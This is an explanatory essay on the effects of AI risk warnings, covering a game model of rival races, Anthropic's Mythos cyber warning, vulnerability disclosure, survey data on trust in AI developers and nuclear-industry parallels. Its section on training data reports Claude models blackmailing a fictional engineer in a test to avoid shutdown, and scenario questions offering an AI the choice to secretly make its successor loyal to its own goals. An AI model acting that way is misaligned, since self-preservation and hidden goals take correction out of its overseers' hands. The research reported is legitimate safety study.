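The rival's belief stays at 0.5 because two effects cancel out. A bigger reward persuades more of the advanced developers to report, which would make each warning a stronger sign of progress. But the rival responds by accelerating more often, which deters just enough advanced developers to bring its belief back to 0.5. A regulator who paid for warnings and studied only the published ones would see accurate reports from the same mix of developers as before, and could easily miss that hazards were setting off races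 more than twice as often.

Whether warnings make the world safer depends on how much the defenders reduce the risk. In Ding's numerical example, defenders remove 3 percentage points of accident risk when they act on a warning, and the rival adds 4 when it accelerates. If b = 2, each warning lowers the risk by 1 point on average. If b = 3, the faster race adds as much risk on average as the defenders remove.

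Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always lower accident risk in this game. The developer's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, so it wouldn't issue a warning that it expected to make the accident more likely. Publicity, legal protection or a subsidy can lead it to issue such a warning anyway. A small reward may still help, because a developer that ignores the harm to everyone else would otherwise warn too rarely. In the example, risk is lowest at b = 1.5.

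A confidential channel to defenders would also help. If it were the only channel and nothing leaked, the rival would learn nothing and keep to its schedule. Suppose instead that developers can also warn publicly, and that a public warning is worth 3 to the developer and a confidential one 2.5, because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced developer gains an extra 0.5 by going public but loses 2 if the rival accelerates, so it prefers the confidential channel whenever the rival accelerates after more than a quarter of public warnings. But if all advanced developers used the confidential channel, the rival would stop reacting to public warnings, and advanced developers would do better by going public again. The rival therefore ends up accelerating after a quarter of public warnings, down from three quarters. About 42% of advanced developers now report their hazards through one channel or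 the other, up from 25%, as do about 46% of less advanced developers, up from 37.5%.

These results depend on the rival still being able to overturn the lead, and on advanced developers having more to lose. If the developer were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress would discourage the rival and the conclusions would reverse. The main results don't require reporting costs to be evenly spread. The rival's belief stays perfectly steady as the reward changes only if the rival has a single known threshold. If its costs of accelerating are uncertain, its belief rises with the reward, though by less than it would if the rival did not react.

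A warning that the developer isn't rewarded for is guaranteed to be safe only if the developer and everyone else face the same accident. Otherwise, a developer might issue a warning that protects its own customers even though the race that follows endangers other people.

### Anthropic's warning and OpenAI's response

Ding introduces the problem with a warning from Anthropic. On 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before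 attackers had similar tools.

Unlike the warning in Ding's game, this one included test scores. They showed a large improvement over Anthropic's previous best model and the highest results of any model so far on a range of coding tasks, so rivals didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the hazard. They could also have read about it 12 days earlier, on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had accidentally left a draft of the announcement where anyone could find it. The draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Google, which trains competing models, was also a launch partner, so a private warning to the same defenders would still have reached a rival.

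A week after the announcement, OpenAI opened its own programme for defenders to thousands of people and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security tasks. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, called this "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", a natural reading given the timing.

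But OpenAI's post doesn't mention Anthropic. OpenAI had started the programme in February, before the leak, and said it was preparing for its own stronger models over the next few months. Ding accepts that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Even if it did, giving defenders wider access is different from rushing the next model, and Ding advises researchers to count only rushing as a dangerous response. The assurance that unrewarded warnings are safe also doesn't clearly apply to Anthropic, which may have gained from the publicity. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation fear-based marketing.

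OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a clearer case of one developer reacting to news about another. On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. They immediately set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. About 88 hours later, by OpenAI's account, the model's agents had proved that the equations describing how fluids move can break down. OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned an Anthropic employee and a New York University mathematician, who had actually solved a related problem.

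OpenAI launched a very large effort within a day because of an inaccurate rumour. The company said the new model's sudden improvement had also inspired the attempt, so the rumour may only have affected its timing. This case supports Ding's assumption that developers react quickly to signs of progress elsewhere. It is weak evidence about warnings, because the rumour mentioned no hazard that might have made OpenAI more careful.

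An older complaint is that warnings about superintelligence attracted the founders of the companies now racing to build it. Altman gave this some support in February 2023 by writing on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. In 2014, Elon Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He helped found OpenAI the following year.

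Some founders read the warnings and entered the field anyway. Showing that the race would have started later without the warnings is much harder, because deep learning was already producing impressive results by 2012 and large companies had commercial reasons to invest in it. Altman's remark is only his own recollection about a prominent critic of his company. The early writing also promised enormous benefits from superintelligence, and those benefits may have attracted founders more than the danger did.

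The complaint that warnings inform rivals is weaker against a general warning than against a developer's description of a new ability in an unreleased model, because rivals already know that AI may become very powerful.

### Information that helps people do harm

Bostrom used the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk from spreading true information. He distinguished several ways this can happen. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can give someone the means to do harm. A general idea can be enough for a skilled person who only needed to know that something was possible. Drawing attention to facts that were already public can also do harm, because attackers learn which of them are worth studying.

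A researcher can leave the details out of a warning, but the warning still spreads the idea and draws attention to it. When Anthropic withheld instructions for attacking unpatched software in April, readers of its announcement still learned that an AI model could find flaws that experts had missed for decades.

OpenAI tried to limit this kind of harm in 2019 by releasing a model in stages. In February it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months while it watched for misuse. In August, two recent graduates released a model they had built that was the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI published the full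 model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave other people at most about six months to prepare. No harm was apparent afterward, possibly because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, because the delay discouraged misuse, or because nobody noticed the misuse that did occur. Calling the caution foolish on that basis would be outcome bias. But the warning was of limited practical use to the public, who had no obvious way to protect themselves from fluent fake text.

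Software flaws are different because somebody can usually fix them. By convention, security researchers tell a program's maintainers first and publish 90 days later, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner. Anthropic follows this practice. For flaws still unfixed in April, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Outsiders have to take the company's word until it releases the details, when anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company knew about the flaw when it said it did.

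Defenders can still receive more warnings than they can handle. In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company had also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

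The number of fixes would have risen later in the 90 days, and Anthropic thought it had missed some repairs that maintainers had not announced. But it also wrote that models with similar skills would soon be widely available. In Ding's terms, slow defenders remove less accident risk, so a faster race can more easily outweigh the benefit of a warning.

A company that tells defenders first must also decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI argued in its April announcement that no company should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and it preferred to verify the identity of anyone who applied. Two days later, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) added that access should grow with trust and safeguards. Anthropic started with a much smaller group and later widened it. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to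 more defenders* (2026) announced that the successor model was available in the company's security product, and in October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Wider access protects more software, but it also gives dishonest applicants more chances to get in.

This practice doesn't transfer easily to long-run risk. If researchers fear that future AI systems will escape human control, they can't report the problem to a maintainer and wait 90 days for a fix. They may be able to tell a government privately, but many measures that could reduce the danger, such as new laws or an agreement among companies, require public discussion.

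### Training AI models on text about dangerous AI

Language models learn by predicting text, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about AI that deceives its makers. A model that has learned to expect such behaviour from AI might imitate it when told to act as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against developers' intentions or human values.

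Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. For the other two, about 1% of the text was invented documents, including news stories, research papers and film plots, and the rest was ordinary text. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

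The team then asked each version 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a choice between two actions, one of which was misaligned. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

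| Text used in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI influences models. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the training text, including fiction and ordinary discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from researchers' warnings. Adding documents about badly behaved AI tests more directly what more such writing would do. It increased misaligned choices by 6 points in the situations the documents covered and had no effect in others.

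In the main training stage, Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text about badly behaved AI. That equals roughly 700,000 articles of 7,000 tokens each, so one more article would have a tiny effect by comparison.

Before release, developers train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After this stage, the version trained on extra text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the version trained on ordinary text. But the harm lasted in some runs where the team added the bad examples near the end of the initial training. The benefit of good examples was more consistent. When the team instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version with good examples scored a few points lower on general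 tests of ability.

These experiments used small models that couldn't carry out complicated tasks, and they tested behaviour crudely, by having the models choose between two written answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result with a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through problems, but left out safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effects.

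The copies still differed in the expected order on questions like those Tice and colleagues had used, but the differences were smaller. OpenAI found no consistent difference in ordinary conversations or in tasks where the model acted as an agent. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the copy trained on text about well-behaved AI. OpenAI had no good explanation for this, but suggested that examples of bad behaviour might help a model learn what to avoid. OpenAI's results are stronger evidence about current systems than those from the small models, and they make the case for keeping quiet look weak.

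Some evidence from Anthropic still supports the hypothesis. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations about AI most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. But the team didn't trace the behaviour to particular texts, so the role of science fiction is an inference.

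Anthropic tried to change these expectations by training models on additional text. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI characters who behave admirably. The blackmail rate in the test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas reduced bad behaviour in such tests almost to zero. The team measured these improvements on a limited set of invented scenarios, and Anthropic doesn't regard the methods as sufficient for more capable models.

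A later study shows how easily further training can undo this kind of remedy. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping business whose dispatchers followed a fair-minded charter even when another choice was more profitable. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that clearly favoured profit, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

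A small amount of later training can also override bad expectations. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% after 2% of its examples favoured the charter. These were artificial tasks, and companies may use better methods than those they have published. But if the result holds more widely, a developer's final training examples matter much more than whether researchers have published warnings.

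Developers choose what their models learn from, so they can reduce any harm from warnings without asking researchers to stop writing them. They don't have to remove every discussion of dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of AIs behaving well worked better than removing all discussion of AI, and many of those examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. They do see a case for filtering out some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when people are watching. A company can leave that material out of its training data while researchers continue to publish it.

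## How the public sees AI scientists and companies

People who hear a researcher's warning or a company's safety claim usually already have an opinion of the people and companies that develop AI, and in American surveys that opinion is mostly poor. The reasons for it matter because evidence of a developer's skill may not reassure someone who doubts its motives.

### AI scientists compared with other scientists

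Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared what American adults think of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They used a nationally representative panel, which answered questions about climate science in November 2023 and about AI and science in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Their 13 questions measure five factors:

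- Credibility covers whether the scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- Prudence covers whether they avoid creating new problems, cutting corners and feeling superior to other people.
- Unbiasedness covers whether they give the public unbiased conclusions and overcome human and political biases.
- Self-correction covers whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and act against fraud.
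- Benefit covers whether their findings have helped the country and people like the respondent.

Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are more favourable. AI scientists scored lower overall than both other groups in both years. Their lowest score was for unintended consequences, at 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, when scientists in general scored 2.85. Walter and colleagues concluded that concern about unintended consequences drives the public's more negative view of AI scientists.

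Their figures suggest a broader problem. In 2025 AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.52 points on unintended consequences, 0.59 on trustworthiness, 0.54 on benefit to the respondent and 0.52 on shared values. They trailed by only 0.11 on cutting corners and 0.05 on feeling superior, the other two prudence questions, so Americans see them as only slightly sloppier, if at all, than other scientists. The question about unintended consequences also covers the effects of the work, so someone could agree that AI science creates new problems while thinking that the scientists are as careful as anyone could be.

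The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) gives the percentages behind the earlier scores. The figures for AI scientists come from February 2024, those for climate scientists from November 2023, and those for scientists in general from both months.

| Share of Americans who agree that the scientists or their work | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
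|---|---|---|---|
| are competent | 49% | 70% | 62% |
| are trustworthy | 28% | 59% | 54% |
| share my values | 15% | 36% | 38% |
| provide unbiased conclusions | 23% | 45% | 47% |
| have benefited people like me | 35% | 60% | 44% |
| create unintended consequences and new problems | 59% | 37% | 40% |
| cut corners to get grants and publish | 43% | 40% | 33% |

Only 28% of respondents agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, but this doesn't necessarily reflect distrust, since only 27% disagreed and 45% chose neither. Many in that last group may never have thought about AI scientists. The question also didn't distinguish between scientists at universities and those at companies, so the result may hide a large difference in trust between the two.

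The same survey asked how much people trusted various groups to act in the best interest of "people like you". Among respondents, 41% trusted medical scientists a lot or a great deal, and 36% trusted scientists in general that much. For AI scientists, it was 12%, slightly below journalists (16%) and above business leaders (5%). Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, describes a similar pattern across wealthy democracies, where people say they have fairly high trust in research as a whole but distrust particular parts of it.

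Public opinion of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although many more people were using chatbots. The scientists' trustworthiness score went from 2.99 to 2.97. The score for benefit to the respondent rose from 3.15 to 3.34, so some people may have found AI more useful without trusting AI scientists more. Walter and colleagues took the lack of overall improvement as a sign that the public's negative view is more than a passing panic about a new technology, though one year is a short time on which to base that conclusion.

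Political ideology made much less difference to views of AI scientists than to views of other scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general. The gap for climate scientists in 2023 was 1.32 points. Dror Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

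### Companies and government in the polls of 2026

In a late September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll was run by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. It followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% versus 54%), so a party divide may be opening over the pace of AI even if views of its scientists have stayed less partisan.

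About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But two thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. When asked which party they trusted to handle AI better, 39% said neither, 23% said the Democrats and 21% said the Republicans.

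Trust in the companies was also low. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In December, Ludwig (2026) reported in the Pew Research Center's *Key finding* that few Americans are confident that technology company leaders will act in the public's best interests.

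Most people who distrust the companies don't want them to abandon AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted developers to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

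Trust in institutions helps predict which AI policies people support. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, including slowing its development or banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to favour restrictions. These are correlations, but they suggest that people who distrust AI companies may be less likely to demand rules if they also distrust the government.

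Comparable evidence from other countries is scarce. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far less popular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five dislike the AI giants. People can dislike a company without distrusting its leaders, so these results don't show whether Britons are more trusting than Americans. Attitudes to AI itself vary widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

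### Lack of knowledge

Scientists who meet public suspicion often assume that people would worry less if they knew more. Social scientists call this assumption the deficit model. It implies that a developer can earn trust by explaining the technology better. *Safe and Sound?* reports interviews with scientists working on new biotechnologies, who expected the public to focus on risks and thought a lack of knowledge was part of the reason.

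The model predicts that people with more education will see less danger in AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found no such difference. Among people with no more than a high-school education, 48.3% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48.1% of those with a four-year degree. Respondents with the most confidence in science as an institution were nearly as worried (48.4%) as those with the least (52.9%). Adults under 26 were the most worried age group, at 57.4%, although young adults have been the quickest to take up AI.

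Graduates were more enthusiastic about AI than the least educated group. They were more likely to expect large benefits for society (27.8% against 20.8%) and much more likely to support industry funding for AI research (60.7% against 39.3%). But a degree is only a rough measure of what someone knows about AI, and graduates also tend to earn more and may expect to gain more from it. The deficit model could therefore partly explain why some people see few benefits in AI, but it doesn't explain why they see danger.

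Research on other sciences supports the model only slightly. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science had slightly more favourable attitudes towards it.

The deficit model is also hard to apply to AI because it assumes that the experts aren't worried, but some senior people at frontier developers are. If the public learned everything these people know, it might become more alarmed.

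Other industries learned long ago that explaining risks to the public is not enough. In 1995 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described how specialists in risk communication first tried to get the numbers right, then told people the numbers, then explained what the numbers meant, and eventually learned that they had to treat the public as partners. He warned that each new industry with a risk problem could repeat this process or start from what its predecessors had learned.

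### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

An industry may also struggle to win trust because one failure does more damage than one success can repair. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that conflicts over risk in a participatory democracy come from technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, not from public ignorance or irrationality.

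Slovic asked 103 students to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and rate how 45 news events would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Kasperson (2011) told a US congressional committee that the only good news in the experiment with even a moderate effect was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal authority to shut the plant down.

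Reacting this way can be reasonable. Suppose careless managers have a serious accident in 10% of years and careful managers in 1%. An accident is then ten times as likely under careless managers, but a year without one is only 1.1 times as likely under careful managers (0.99 ÷ 0.90). An observer would need about 24 safe years to offset a single accident. Good news can count for more if careless managers would rarely produce it. This may be why the advisory board did so well, since careless managers would be reluctant to let their neighbours close the plant.

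Later researchers found that the asymmetry between good and bad news is real but depends on the audience and the type of news. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon repeated the test in Britain in 2004, with 396 people and news about genetically modified food. Bad news again had the larger effect overall, but people who already had firm opinions interpreted the news to fit them. A year later, Mathew White and Richard Eiser pointed out that much of Slovic's bad news described specific events, while much of his good news described general policies, which may have exaggerated the difference.

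The asymmetry is hard to test on AI with existing surveys. It describes how people lose trust, but the scores for AI scientists were already low in 2024 and hardly changed the next year. Walter and colleagues' figures also end before the incidents of 2026. Quinnipiac asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, and about half expected more harm both times. That question doesn't measure trust, however, and people may expect little harm to themselves from a break-in at a software company. If Slovic is right, developers have most to lose among the many people who have not yet made up their minds about them.

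### Competence, honesty and goodwill

In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that trust in someone depends on separate judgments of their ability, integrity and benevolence. A listener might think a company's engineers are brilliant and still suspect them of hiding bad results or not caring what happens to everyone else.

This account fits the American data better than the deficit model does. In February 2024, 49% of respondents agreed that AI scientists were competent and 11% disagreed. On honesty, 23% agreed that these scientists give the public unbiased conclusions and 38% disagreed. The answers were worst on shared values, which come close to goodwill, with 15% agreeing and 35% disagreeing. In both years, AI scientists trailed other scientists much less on competence than on trustworthiness or values.

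Surveys can't establish which attitude came first. People may distrust AI scientists because they think the scientists have different values, or they may dislike AI and then assume its makers are unlike them. *The (im-)moral scientist?* reviews earlier research that gives some support to the second possibility. People selectively trust scientific findings that fit their moral values, and find a hypothesis less credible if it offends them.

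In either case, further proof of technical skill, such as record test scores, would do little to reassure the public, because few people express doubts about that skill. It could even alarm people, because greater skill makes someone with bad aims or poor judgment more dangerous. Those who worry about unintended consequences may also expect larger ones from a more capable system.

The survey asked only whether AI scientists are "competent", and people may have taken this to mean skill at building impressive systems rather than at keeping them under control. Good evidence that a developer can predict and limit what its models do would be directly relevant to the fear of unintended consequences. But people would still have to believe that the developer had reported the evidence honestly and would delay a profitable product if the evidence were bad.

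### How nuclear power lost and regained support

The nuclear industry spent decades trying to reassure people with technical evidence. In 1975 a large study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that, in a given year, an accident at one of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. Reviewers then found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but the operator played it down at first and gave state officials conflicting information.

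Utilities ordered no new reactors in the United States for about thirty years after 1978. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand were also responsible, and orders had begun to fall before the accident. Distrust had a more visible effect when the government looked for a place to bury nuclear waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987 over the state's objections, and the industry later paid for television advertisements there saying the waste was safe. James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz surveyed Nevadans and found that the advertisements had turned more viewers against the project than towards it.

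People's fear of radiation depends on its source. Slovic (2012) explains in *The perception gap* that the public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as riskier than most radiation experts do, but rates medical X-rays and natural radon gas as less risky. General ignorance of radiation would not produce this pattern, which Slovic attributes partly to how much people trust whoever manages the risk. X-rays also bring the patient an obvious benefit, so trust in doctors is probably only part of the explanation.

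Wanting to seem safe can also make an industry less safe. After the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, the plant's operator, TEPCO, admitted that it had known it needed better protection against tsunamis and severe accidents. It had held back partly because it feared the precautions would alarm the public and encourage lawsuits. TEPCO had told people for years that the plant was safe, and improving it would have cast doubt on that.

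Nuclear power has since recovered much of its support in the United States. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who favour it rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. Concern about energy prices, climate change and foreign fuel supplies is a more likely cause than improved safety. By 2025, American plants had run for more than forty years without an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. After that accident in 1979, the industry also set up its own inspectorate, whose reports affect what plants pay for insurance. But these improvements were mostly in place by 2016, so they can't explain the timing of the recovery.

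In Walter and colleagues' 2025 data, people's belief that AI science benefits them and the country predicted support for federal AI funding better than their views of the scientists' credibility or prudence did. AI companies might therefore gain public acceptance without being trusted. However, all five factors and ideology together explained only about a fifth of the variation in support for funding.

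Finland took a different approach to nuclear waste by giving each municipality a legal veto over a repository. The council of Eurajoki voted to accept a repository in 2000. The veto resembles the advisory board in Slovic's experiment because it let local people refuse. Eurajoki already depended on nuclear plants for jobs and taxes, so the veto alone doesn't explain the vote. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, had recommended a similarly patient approach for the United States. They wanted the government to postpone the permanent repository and store the waste at the plants, to allow time to resolve the social and political problems.

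AI developers will find it hard to build a long record of safe operation because they replace their models every few months. A utility, by contrast, can run much the same reactor for forty years, and each safe year is evidence about the next. AI developers could give outsiders the power to refuse without such a record, although nobody can offer a veto to everyone a powerful AI system might affect.

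### Deserving trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks organisations are wrong to set out to increase trust. In her Reith Lectures for the BBC in 2002 and in later talks, she argued that people should trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. The investors who lost their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had trusted too much. O'Neill calls someone trustworthy if they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. An organisation can try to meet that standard and give people evidence that it does, but they must decide whether to trust it.

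By this standard, the 74% of Americans who have little or no trust in AI company leaders aren't necessarily making a mistake that the companies should correct. They are right if the leaders are gambling with people's lives, as Coxon believes. If the leaders are instead careful and honest, the distrust is mistaken, and better evidence could help. We can't tell from an opinion poll which is true. A rise in trust would be bad if the companies achieved it by advertising or concealing problems.

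Walter and colleagues suggest responding to the public's unease with transparent, continuing assessment of how well companies or governments regulate AI. But O'Neill has warned that publishing more information does little for people who can't judge it, and may encourage organisations to write evasively. Most people can't assess a long technical report on a new model, but they can more easily understand who examined the model, who paid the examiners, and whether the examiners could stop its release.

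## How listeners judge a claim from someone with a stake in it

Few people can repeat a developer's tests, but anyone can ask whether the developer would have made the same statement if it were false. Listeners learn nothing when a company calls its system safe if it would have done so whatever the tests found, or when it issues a warning that it would have issued without any sign of danger.

### How far a statement should change a listener's mind

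Bayes's theorem, a basic result in probability theory, gives an exact rule. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if the claim is false. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

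The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds the listener should hold afterwards.

Suppose a listener thinks a new AI system has a 70% chance of being safe, or odds of 7 to 3 (2.33). Its developer says "safe" 95% of the time when a system is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so hearing "safe" from the developer raises the odds to 2.77 and the probability to about 73%. An independent checker says "safe" 90% of the time when a system is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. The checker's ratio is 4.5, so hearing "safe" from the checker instead raises the odds from 2.33 to 10.5 and the probability to about 91%.

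| | Developer | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Says "safe" when the system is safe | 95% | 90% |
| Says "safe" when the system is unsafe | 80% | 20% |
| Listener's probability after hearing "safe" | 73% | 91% |
| Listener's probability if the speaker won't say "safe" | 37% | 23% |

The checker is more convincing even though it approves slightly fewer of the safe systems, because it rarely approves an unsafe one. The developer in this example may be honest, but its tests may miss most dangers, or its staff may read ambiguous results optimistically. So a listener who believes a company's leaders are sincere still has to ask how good their tests are.

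The same arithmetic applies to warnings. Suppose a listener thinks AI has a 30% chance of being dangerous enough to justify a slowdown. A company that expects warnings to impress investors might warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, so its warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 36%. A scientist with nothing to sell might warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. The same warning from that scientist should raise the estimate to 77%.

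Nobody can look up these percentages. Disagreements about a company's warning are often about how readily the company would give a false one.

### Cheap talk and silence

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is no harder or riskier for the speaker to make when it is false than when it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want similar things. A faulty product can bankrupt the company that makes it, so customers can usually believe the company when it tells them to stop using one. Cheap talk is much less informative when the speaker wants the listener to reach the same conclusion whatever the truth is, as a developer does when it calls its product safe.

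Amodei's assurance in November that "the right choices" can make AI's risks very small gives listeners little reason to believe it, because nobody could show for years that it was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Statements of fact about a product are more credible, since a company that lies about its tests risks lawsuits and leaks.

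If developers can prove good results, listeners might be able to learn from the ones who say nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods. Suppose a test scores AI systems for safety from 0 to 100 and every score is equally likely. A developer can publish its score or keep quiet, but can't lie about it. If listeners assume that silent developers have an average score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish. Listeners then realise that the silent ones score between 0 and 50, and lower their estimate to 25. Developers above 25 now publish too. This continues until only developers that scored 0 have no reason to publish, so listeners can assume that a silent developer scored 0.

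The argument fails when listeners can't tell what a developer knows, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test. A developer with a poor score can now keep quiet and pass for one that has no score. If we rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, developers publish only above a threshold t, which equals the average score of everyone who stays silent:

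t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5t)

Developers that score below about 41 out of 100 hide their results, and listeners treat every silent developer as if it had scored 41. If 90% of developers had run the test, they would hide only scores below 24. A law requiring every developer to run a test could therefore make silence more revealing, even if it didn't require anyone to publish the score.

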